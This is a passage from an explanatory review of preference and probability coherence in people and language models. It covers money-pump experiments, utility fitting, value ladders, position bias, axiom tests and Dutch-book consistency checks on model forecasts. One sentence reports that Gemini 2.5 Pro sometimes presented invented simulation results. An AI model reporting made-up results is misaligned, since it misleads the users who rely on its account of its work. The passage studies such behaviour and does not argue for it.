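The word "optimal" in the paper's title also depends on what a brain can do. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying both scores equally might work better, but assume that this would take too much energy. Software can avoid late noise by keeping exact totals. A language model that picks its answer partly by chance has something like late noise, but its developer can turn the randomness down, which amplifies all the differences equally. So a good design can produce incoherent choices, but the reason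 for that design may not apply to an artificial agent.

### Taking money from people

A few experimenters have built real money pumps. They used preference reversals, in which someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Arkes and colleagues describe two gambles that often produce them:

- the safer gamble has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1;
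- the riskier gamble has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

Each gamble pays about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer one but ask a higher price for the riskier one. Suppose someone prefers the safer gamble but says she would sell it for $3 and the riskier one for $5. An experimenter sells her the riskier gamble for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3. She ends up with neither gamble and $2 less than she started with.

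Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published the first such experiment in 1985, in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Chu and Chu followed in 1990 with *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, then Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in 2003 and Cherry and Shogren in 2007. Arkes and colleagues summarize the results.

| Experiment | What happened to the reversals |
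|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, 1985 | Equally frequent, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, at most two rounds of trading | Fell from 39 to 5 |
| Chu and Chu, unlimited rounds | Fell from 55 to 1 after three rounds |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003 | Fell from 33% to about half that after three rounds, and to below 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren, 2007 | Stopped in all but 2 of 54 people after three rounds |

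Most people therefore stopped within a few rounds. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) points out that Chu and Chu forced subjects to make the trades their answers implied. So the experiment shows how people respond to an obvious loss minutes after their mistake, but not whether a swindler could have talked them into the trades.

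The subjects also avoided reversals with new gambles. In the 2003 experiment, these included imaginary gambles with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007, people avoided reversals even when they had only heard about money pumps and lost nothing themselves. Subjects mostly avoided reversals by lowering their prices for the riskier gambles. They then put lower values on other lotteries with a small chance of winning, which suggests that they had partly just learned to pay less for long shots.

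In ordinary markets, reversals seldom lead so directly to losses. Someone who thinks a mug is worth $5 might bid $8 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If that bid is $4, she still gets a bargain and has no reason to notice her mistake. Cox and Grether had earlier found fewer reversals after five rounds of auctions, but Loomes and colleagues suggest that people may have been copying earlier prices instead of correcting themselves. When they controlled for this, reversals didn't decline with experience.

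Some reversals may be random errors, like the apparent cycles among gambles. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) re-examined earlier data and found that when people had a financial reason to state their true prices, stable preferences with some error explained their behaviour as well as any model could.

Loomes and colleagues think people outside the laboratory avoid money pumps mainly through simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. An AI system could follow similar rules, but we can't assume it would learn as quickly as Chu and Chu's subjects. If it keeps no record of its losses and its developer doesn't retrain it, it will be as easy to exploit the hundredth time as the first.

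### Whether incoherence costs anything

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitivity, none of which showed anyone repeatedly losing money through cyclic choices among three or more options. Among 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, only the four experiments in the table tested whether reversals left people worse off. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events both happening were more likely than one of them happening.

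The lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful reflects what researchers have studied more than how much harm incoherence does. Arkes and colleagues accept that it doesn't show incoherence is harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and those who tested for it and found none may have struggled to publish.

A few studies have compared coherence with success. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of each person's probability estimates did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In 2011 Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated expected utility and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled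 for attitudes to risk. But participants may have cared about more than money, so the incoherent ones didn't necessarily get more of what they wanted.

By contrast, Choi and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who choose more consistently tend to live in wealthier households. But consistency may not be what makes them wealthier, since people who answer an experimenter's questions carefully may also manage their bills carefully. To test whether consistency increases wealth, researchers would have to make people more consistent and then see whether they prospered. The money-pump experiments did make people more consistent, but the experimenters themselves imposed the losses.

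People may lose little from incoherent choices because the simple rules that can produce them often work well. For example, an investor can compare two funds on the feature that best predicts returns, and consider the next feature only if the funds tie. Arkes and colleagues note that such rules can lead to intransitive choices, but they identify conditions under which such a rule makes the same choices as a formula that weighs all the features. In a study of 51 environments, at least one of these conditions held in 90–97% of comparisons. If the investor has little data from which to estimate the weights, the simple rule is likely to be more accurate than the formula. These results don't depend on having a human brain, so they apply to artificial agents too, although an agent with plenty of data has less to gain from the simple rule.

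## Tests of language models' preferences

Researchers study the preferences of language models much as Tversky studied people's preferences between gambles, by asking for many choices between two options. They can start a new conversation for every question, so earlier choices don't affect later ones. But a model's choice can depend on details that should make no difference, such as which option comes first. Researchers differ in how they treat these effects, which is one reason they reach different conclusions.

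### Fitting utilities to choices

In a typical test, the researcher describes two states of the world, labelled A and B, and asks the model to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. The researcher asks each question several times, with the options in both orders, then finds the utilities that best fit the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used this method in *Utility Engineering* (2025), and later researchers have reused their list of 510 outcomes or their way of fitting utilities.

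They fit what statisticians call a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average each time the question comes up. If μ(x) is the average utility of x and σ(x) is how much it typically varies, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If both σs are 1, an outcome whose average utility is higher by 1 wins about 76% of the time, and one whose average is higher by 3 wins about 98% of the time.

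A language model can therefore choose somewhat erratically and still fit well. But its majority choices can't form a cycle, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time. A researcher can test the fit by holding back some of the choices and predicting them from the rest.

Mazeika and colleagues report that current models' preferences are highly coherent in this sense, and that coherence increases with model size. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that larger models' preferences are more transitive, fit a utility function better and agree more closely with expected utility. Some of the fitted utilities were presumably not intended by developers, such as valuing human lives differently depending on the country.

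Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it's easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. How easy depends on the length of the list. If coin tosses decided every comparison among three outcomes, the choices would be transitive three times out of four. With ten outcomes, the chance falls to about one in ten million, so a good fit across hundreds of outcomes is unlikely to be an accident. But a good fit doesn't show how the model would choose if the outcomes were changed, which Ajayi and colleagues went on to test.

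### Making one option better

If someone prefers a generator to a holiday, she should still prefer the generator when its quality improves. Ajayi and colleagues used this idea to build "value ladders". They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one valued property at a time. People reviewed the ladders, GPT-5.5 checked that each step was an improvement, and one hundred ladders of seven tiers passed.

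The researchers then compared every tier with the same 30 statements from outside its ladder, asking each question ten times in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the tiers improve. They call this strict monotonicity. Their example of a curve that passes is

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90.

If the fifth number were 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fifth tier slightly less often than the fourth. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that pass. Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers tested these with reasoning off and on.

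| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a clear trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

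Reasoning raised the scores of five of these six models, but size had no consistent effect. Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, may make the small model more coherent.

Across the 16 configurations, an average of only 59.5% of curves passed. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are. But their measure is strict, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at any point. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of choosing one tier over the comparison statement and a 60% chance of choosing the next better tier. In 20 independent trials of each, there is about a one-in-five chance that the model would choose the better tier fewer times than the worse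 one, and this can happen at each of a curve's six steps.

The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to 0, and most win rates were close to 0 or 1, so chance alone probably doesn't explain most of the failures. But the measure is severe. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had only its initial training on text, scored lowest, with only 10.1% of its curves passing. Yet the closest curve without reversals accounted for 96% of the variation in its win rates, about as much as for any model. The researchers read this model's win rates from its internal probabilities instead of counting its answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail.

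The measure is also lenient because a flat curve passes. If a model prefers the comparison statement to all seven tiers every time, its win rates are all 0 and never fall. That may be coherent, since even the best generator might be worth less than curing a disease, but a model could also get a flat curve by ignoring the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and notably flat curves. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves.

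Opus did notice the improvements, since it picked the better of two tiers on the same ladder more than 98% of the time. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers the better generator to the worse one, the worse one to the holiday, and the holiday to the better generator. But many failed curves needn't contain a cycle. If a model chooses the worse generator over the holiday with probability 0.90 and the better one with probability 0.85, it still prefers both generators to the holiday.

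### Preferences as incentives

Even if a utility function predicts a model's choices between outcomes, the model may not work any harder to bring about the outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and political policies. The utilities predicted choices that had not been used to fit them with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never less than 88.9%.

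Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in half the prompts and from the bottom third in the other half. Three other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised.

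| Comparison | How often the first version won | Model–task combinations with a clear effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| With or without an appeal to do well | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models didn't do better work when the sponsor offered outcomes they preferred than when it offered outcomes they ranked low or offered nothing.

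An agent that didn't mind effort would do its best for either prize, so equal quality alone wouldn't show that it was indifferent to the prizes. But these models evidently weren't doing their best, because a direct appeal improved their work. The appeal also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer reports, so length may explain some of the improvement. Even so, the models were able to change their work in ways the judges rated more highly, and the prizes didn't lead them to do so.

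The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. They didn't ignore the promised outcomes completely, because their work got worse when the sponsor offered to fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done without a promise. Developers may have trained the models to respond this way to harmful requests, and such a response needn't involve weighing outcomes on a single scale.

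A model's other behaviour sometimes follows its stated preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the preferences had mixed effects or none on task performance. A utility function fitted to choices between outcomes may therefore predict similar choices, such as which charity a model recommends, without predicting how well it writes.

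### Order and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied how the presentation of financial options affects the choices of twelve models that answer without reasoning first. The models chose between portfolios with different expected returns and risks, such as a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%.

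Before it answers, a language model calculates a score for each possible next word or letter. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores for the two labels and t is the temperature, the odds of answering A instead of B are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / t).

Buchanan and Foster point out that economists use the same formula for people whose choices depend partly on utility and partly on chance. Economists have to estimate people's utilities from their choices, but researchers can read the scores directly from a model whose developer publishes its internal parameters. For the other models, Buchanan and Foster mostly had to estimate the odds from repeated answers.

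Scores can also depend on an option's position. Suppose a model adds 2 points to the score of whichever portfolio comes first, and values portfolio X 1 point more than portfolio Y. With X first, X leads by 3 points, so at a temperature of 1 the model chooses X about 95% of the time. With Y first, Y leads by 1 point, so the model chooses Y about 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster correct for this by subtracting the second lead from the first and halving the result, which gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, the true difference in value.

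After this correction, the models did well on most tests. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. When Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third in 86% of cases. Every other model did so in at least 95% of cases, and a model that chose at random would do so in about 50%.

These scores can miss cycles in a model's choices because they correct for option order by averaging the results from both orders. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If it is offered X or Y, then Y or Z, then Z or X, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. After averaging, the researcher sees only indifference, but a trader could still exploit the model by always listing first the option he wants it to choose.

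Most of the models had a strong position bias when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, since the model gets the same portfolio either way and a coherent agent can use position to break a tie. But they find that the bias also affects choices between options nearly equal in value, where it can leave the user worse off.

The models also failed a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that Latty and Beekman's slime moulds violated. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the original two, and measured how much this changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is 2/(1 + r), so 1 means no change and 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third. The average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to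 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of about 15. A change in the odds doesn't always reverse the preference, but it can when the original two portfolios are close in value.

Despite these effects, Buchanan and Foster could describe each model's attitude to risk with a single number β, by assuming that a portfolio's utility is

expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²).

All twelve models were risk-averse, but their degree of risk aversion, β, ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. A model with the lowest β would choose a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30% over one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, while a model with the highest β would choose the safer portfolio. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt either of two target risk attitudes. Its later choices closely matched the targets, so developers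 can deliberately set at least this kind of preference.

A change in a model's role can alter its preferences too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on their deployment context. Averaging over the order of the options can't remove this inconsistency, which comes from the rest of the prompt.

### Transitivity in Llama models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on gambles like Tversky's. One gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75, and so on. The researchers wrote each question in six formats and collected 60,000 choices.

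The researchers applied two tests that psychologists use on people. One checks whether the options chosen more than half the time form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The other checks whether a changing mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. Only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons gave substantial evidence of a violation, and 10 of those came from the mixture test. All 11 involved model versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and 7 involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the question gave the chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, although the gambles were the same in every format.

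Song and colleagues combined the two orders of each question, so a model that always chose the first gamble, or chose at random, would choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time and pass both tests. The base models' perfect record may therefore mean that they had transitive preferences or that they had hardly any preferences.

### Reasoning and the four axioms

Buchanan and Foster, and Song and colleagues, both made the models answer with a single letter or number, so the models could not reason first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning consistently improved their compliance with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

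- For Completeness, the researchers asked each question in both orders. A model failed if it called the options incomparable or if its preference changed with the order.
- For Transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent and causing a death.
- For Continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. A model should switch to the gamble only once.
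- For Independence, they checked whether mixing two options with the same third option reversed a preference, as when $30 and $20 each become a 67% chance of that amount and a 33% chance of $10.

The first test defines Completeness more narrowly than the axiom does. An indifferent agent may pick whichever option comes first, although here it could also have answered "Indifferent". In the last two tests, the prompt included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and calculates correctly will pass, whatever its preferences would have been without it. These tests therefore can't reveal Allais preferences.

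Reasoning also made the models' choices more sensitive to the size of the payoffs when they weren't told what to maximize. In choices between a sure amount and a gamble, Qwen3 4B switched sharply to the gamble once its average payoff was higher, whereas models without reasoning often responded only weakly to the difference. Tak and colleagues found that one model without reasoning, Olmo 3 7B, mostly followed the order of the options, which made it appear indifferent between gambles with known and unknown odds.

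Some of the prices that models gave could lose them money. Tak and colleagues asked for the lowest price at which a model would sell an ordinary item, such as a mug, and the highest price it would pay for one. People usually ask more to sell than they would pay to buy, but every model tested would, on average, pay more than it asked. If a model bought a mug for $8 and sold it back for $6, a trader could make $2 from it in every round. The items were hypothetical and each question came in a separate conversation, so a model that remembered the first trade might not accept the second.

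Hypothetical questions can also make it unclear what the model is answering. When Qwen3 8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because it couldn't receive money, but then answered that it preferred the $30.

### How the results fit together

Each test can give the wrong impression in its own way.

| Test | What it requires | What could pass without stable preferences | What could fail despite coherent preferences |
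|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted utilities | One scale predicts most choices | A model whose ranking changes in another role | A model that is indifferent between most outcomes |
| Value ladders | Improving an option never lowers its win rate | A model that ignores the improvements | A model with slightly noisy answers |
| Prizes for writing | Preferred outcomes bring better work | A model that responds to the wording of some prizes | A model that doesn't believe in the sponsor |
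| Identical portfolios | Position doesn't affect the choice | A model that always picks at random | A model that breaks ties by position |
| Llama gambles | Choices fit a ranking or a mixture of rankings | A model that always takes the first gamble | A model that makes enough random errors |
| Four axioms | Answers satisfy each axiom's test | A model that only follows the instruction to maximize money | A model that picks the first option when indifferent |

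The high accuracy of fitted utilities is compatible with the low scores on value ladders. A model could rank most outcomes consistently and still fail many curves, because a curve passes only if all six of its steps do. If each step had a 92% chance of passing, independently of the others, about 0.92⁶ = 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found.

The disagreement about scale also depends partly on how hard the test is. When models chose directly between two tiers of the same ladder, GPT-5.4 Nano picked the better one 95.8% of the time without reasoning, Mini 98.4% and the full GPT-5.4 99.0%. The larger models were therefore more consistent on these easy comparisons, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' results, but they were not more consistent on the full ladders. This is only one family of models, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer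 the most capable models, so newer ones may behave differently.

Reasoning probably helps most when there is a calculation to do or a widely shared standard to apply. A model that works out the average payout of a gamble will get the same answer whichever option is listed first. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because it includes four ladders about life and species and only one about religion.

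Preferential gaps could explain some of the remaining failures. Suppose a model can't compare a more generous pension with greater religious freedom, but has to choose one. Some detail in the wording may lead it to pick the pension at one tier and religious freedom at the next, even though the pension has improved. Its choices would look like a cycle even though it never had a preference between the two. The gap would still violate Completeness, but it wouldn't expose the model to Gustafsson's pump for cyclic preferences, and a model that followed Thornley's policy could avoid losses altogether.

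Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using forced choices alone. They could also let models answer "no preference", without counting that as a failure, and then improve one of the options. A model with a gap, unlike an indifferent one, should keep answering "no preference" through several tiers of improvement. A gap can't explain the result if the model instead states a firm preference each time and those preferences form a cycle regardless of which option comes first.

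## Tests of language models' probability judgments

Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts contradict each other without waiting to see how the events turn out. They ask the model for the probabilities of several related events, usually in separate conversations, and look for violations of the probability axioms. By the Dutch book theorem, any violation lets a bettor guarantee a profit against the model, so the size of that profit can serve as a measure of incoherence.

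### Betting against a model's answers

Suppose a model gives these answers about a bill in parliament.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The bill passes | 60% |
| The bill doesn't pass | 60% |
| The president signs it, if it passes | 50% |
| The bill passes and the president signs it | 40% |

The first two answers should add up to 100%. The last should be 30%, because half of 60% is 30%.

A bettor can exploit the second mistake by selling the model, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and the president signs it. He then spends 30 cents on a ticket that pays 50 cents if the bill passes, and agrees that if it does pass, he will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the president signs. If the bill fails, he keeps the 10 cents left from the first sale. If it passes, he uses the 50 cents he collects to buy the last ticket, which covers the $1 he owes if the president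 signs, so he still keeps the 10 cents whether or not the president signs.

A bettor's profit depends on how much he bets, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) fixes the stakes by treating the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated bookmaker, whose prices move as people bet. A bettor who moves a price from p to q gains ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The paper measures inconsistency by the largest profit he can guarantee. For the first two answers about the bill, he does best by moving both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. He loses 18 cents on whichever event happens and gains 22 cents on the other, so he makes about 4 cents either way.

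This measure gives more weight to inconsistencies involving probabilities near 0 or 1. Answers of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation guarantee a profit of 1 cent, while answers of 89% and 1% guarantee nearly 6 cents, although both pairs have sums ten points away from 100%.

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using consistency checks to evaluate models when nobody can verify their answers. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed even simple checks such as negation. However, the researchers scored each kind of check differently, which made the results hard to combine.

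Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models deviated from the probability axioms in the same systematic ways as people. The models' answers to repeated questions about the same event also varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths relate these patterns to a theory that people judge probability by imagining a few cases. Under this theory, someone who imagines ten cases will typically be off by about 16 percentage points when the true probability is 50%, but by only about 7 when it is 5%.

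### Ten checks on forecasters

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, with and without written reasoning, on questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, a forecaster's average squared error. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each check on the market questions by at least 1 cent. The last two columns show how strongly violations correlated with worse Brier scores across the forecasters.

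| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A changes nothing | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
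| And | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals its average over B and not-B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

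The conditional checks predicted accuracy best. The negation check predicted it poorly on the news questions, and a forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass that check.

With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than those between the Brier score and the models' error rates on a general exam (0.55 and 0.38). Much of the link may therefore exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure, which compares violations with the noise expected from a forecaster that samples possible futures, gave higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from a small set of models.

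### Updating on evidence

A model can also update its probabilities incoherently. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models that had only their initial training on text. In one example, a speaker expressed a preference for social observers. The researchers measured how much this remark changed a model's odds that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. They compared this with the change implied by the probabilities the model gave for a fan of each author making that remark.

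The correlation between actual and implied changes ranged from 0.48 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 in a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model. But every model changed its odds too little. Where the evidence should have multiplied the odds by four, the Qwen model typically only doubled them. The correlation doesn't reflect this shortfall, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1.

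Other tests look for predictable changes in a model's confidence. If someone is 60% confident of rain but expects to be 70% confident after thinking about it, she should be 70% confident already. *Martingale Score* (2025) checks for this in written reasoning by testing whether a model's initial opinion predicts which way that opinion will move. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that models violate this requirement in controlled experiments with simple random sequences.

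Reasoning makes a large difference to models' probability judgments. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify invented proteins from the results of experiments. The prompt included the starting probabilities and everything else needed to apply Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian when it reasoned.

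Filbry and colleagues also made a version in which no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the necessary method but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These tasks supply all the relevant probabilities, which real problems rarely do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines games where a model has to infer an opponent's strategy, and reports that updating became less Bayesian as the interaction went on. In early rounds, the model's internal representations followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs did.

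### Goldstein's argument

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that incoherence is inherent in how language models produce answers. A model answers by choosing likely next words, so when asked how likely an event is, it selects a statement about probability that is likely to follow the question. Goldstein thinks this is a different task from estimating the event's probability.

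Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, but the model's answers are not if it always picks the likeliest statement. It then answers 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because the second and third hypotheses both give "A or B" 30% and are together more likely than the first. If it bets at these probabilities with tickets that pay $100 when they win, it buys tickets on A and B for $70 in total and sells one on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses' probabilities and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which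 are coherent.

Goldstein makes a similar argument about preferences. If a model's confidence is split among several rankings of three actions, its most likely answers can form a cycle, as the votes of Bales's company board did.

The argument mainly assumes two things. First, the model's word probabilities reflect what the words mean, so its answers about A and about "A or B" draw on the same hypotheses. Second, the model remains uncertain about which statement of probability comes next. If it worked out the average of 21% before answering, it could put nearly all its confidence in the words "21%", and the problem would disappear. Goldstein thinks training discourages this, because people's writing contains many different opinions about how likely things are and because training penalizes extreme predictions.

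That reply is weaker for models further trained on how events turned out. If the model's confidence in each of the three hypotheses is justified, answering 21% for A gives the lowest expected Brier score, and answering 30% raises it by 0.09², or about 0.008. Training on the Brier score therefore pushes a model towards the average rather than the most likely statement.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' checks to Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting, with mixed results. After training, the guaranteed profit from betting against the model's inconsistent forecasts was 15% lower overall and 67% lower on the consequence check, but 46% higher on the negation check.

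The strongest evidence against a built-in barrier comes from models that reason before answering. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short sets of records, such as news sources' reports on whether a textile plant would close. He asked in separate conversations for the probability of closure, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was careful or careless. In this example the correct answers are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, and they fit together because

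0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probability implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average discrepancy equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. The two most coherent models used the fewest words, and when different wordings of a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

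Potash's questions can be answered from the records in the prompt, and the discrepancies were smallest where the records gave every number. Forecasts about the real world are harder to keep consistent. When Filbry and colleagues asked related forecasting questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and axiom produced a Dutch book more than half the time. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

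Goldstein anticipated this difference. He suggests that each conversation might contain a coherent agent even if the underlying model isn't one, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit. But separate conversations can also contradict each other because they turn up different evidence, which is unrelated to next-word prediction. Ten human analysts who each researched one question alone would contradict each other for the same reason.

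Researchers can also avoid the problem in Goldstein's example by not having the model state a probability. They can instead ask it whether A is true and measure the probability it gives to "yes". These probabilities are coherent if Goldstein's first assumption holds. He replies that they don't guide the model's actions as beliefs would. That objection matters if the model is used as an agent, but not if it is only used for forecasts.

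His title is still correct in one sense, because no finite reasoner can be ideally rational about every logical truth. But the argument doesn't show that a language model must be much less coherent than other reasoners with limited time.

### Accurate forecasts from incoherent answers

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them more coherent, but the forecasts didn't become reliably more accurate. Their program asked the model about related events and replaced its forecast with the price that the most successful bettor would have moved it to. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program targeted, but not reliably on other checks.

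In the bill example, lowering both forecasts from 60% to 50% makes the pair more accurate whether or not the bill passes. But if it passes, the correction has made the forecast that it would pass less accurate and improved only the forecast that it would fail. Someone who wanted only the first forecast would have been better off with the original 60%.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, looked for a way to correct forecasts using the evidence behind them. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast groups of related events. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasoning in a group and revise the forecasts, rewarding it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the originals. They also tried simpler corrections.

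| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities add up to 1" | Change in violations of "a consequence is at least as likely" |
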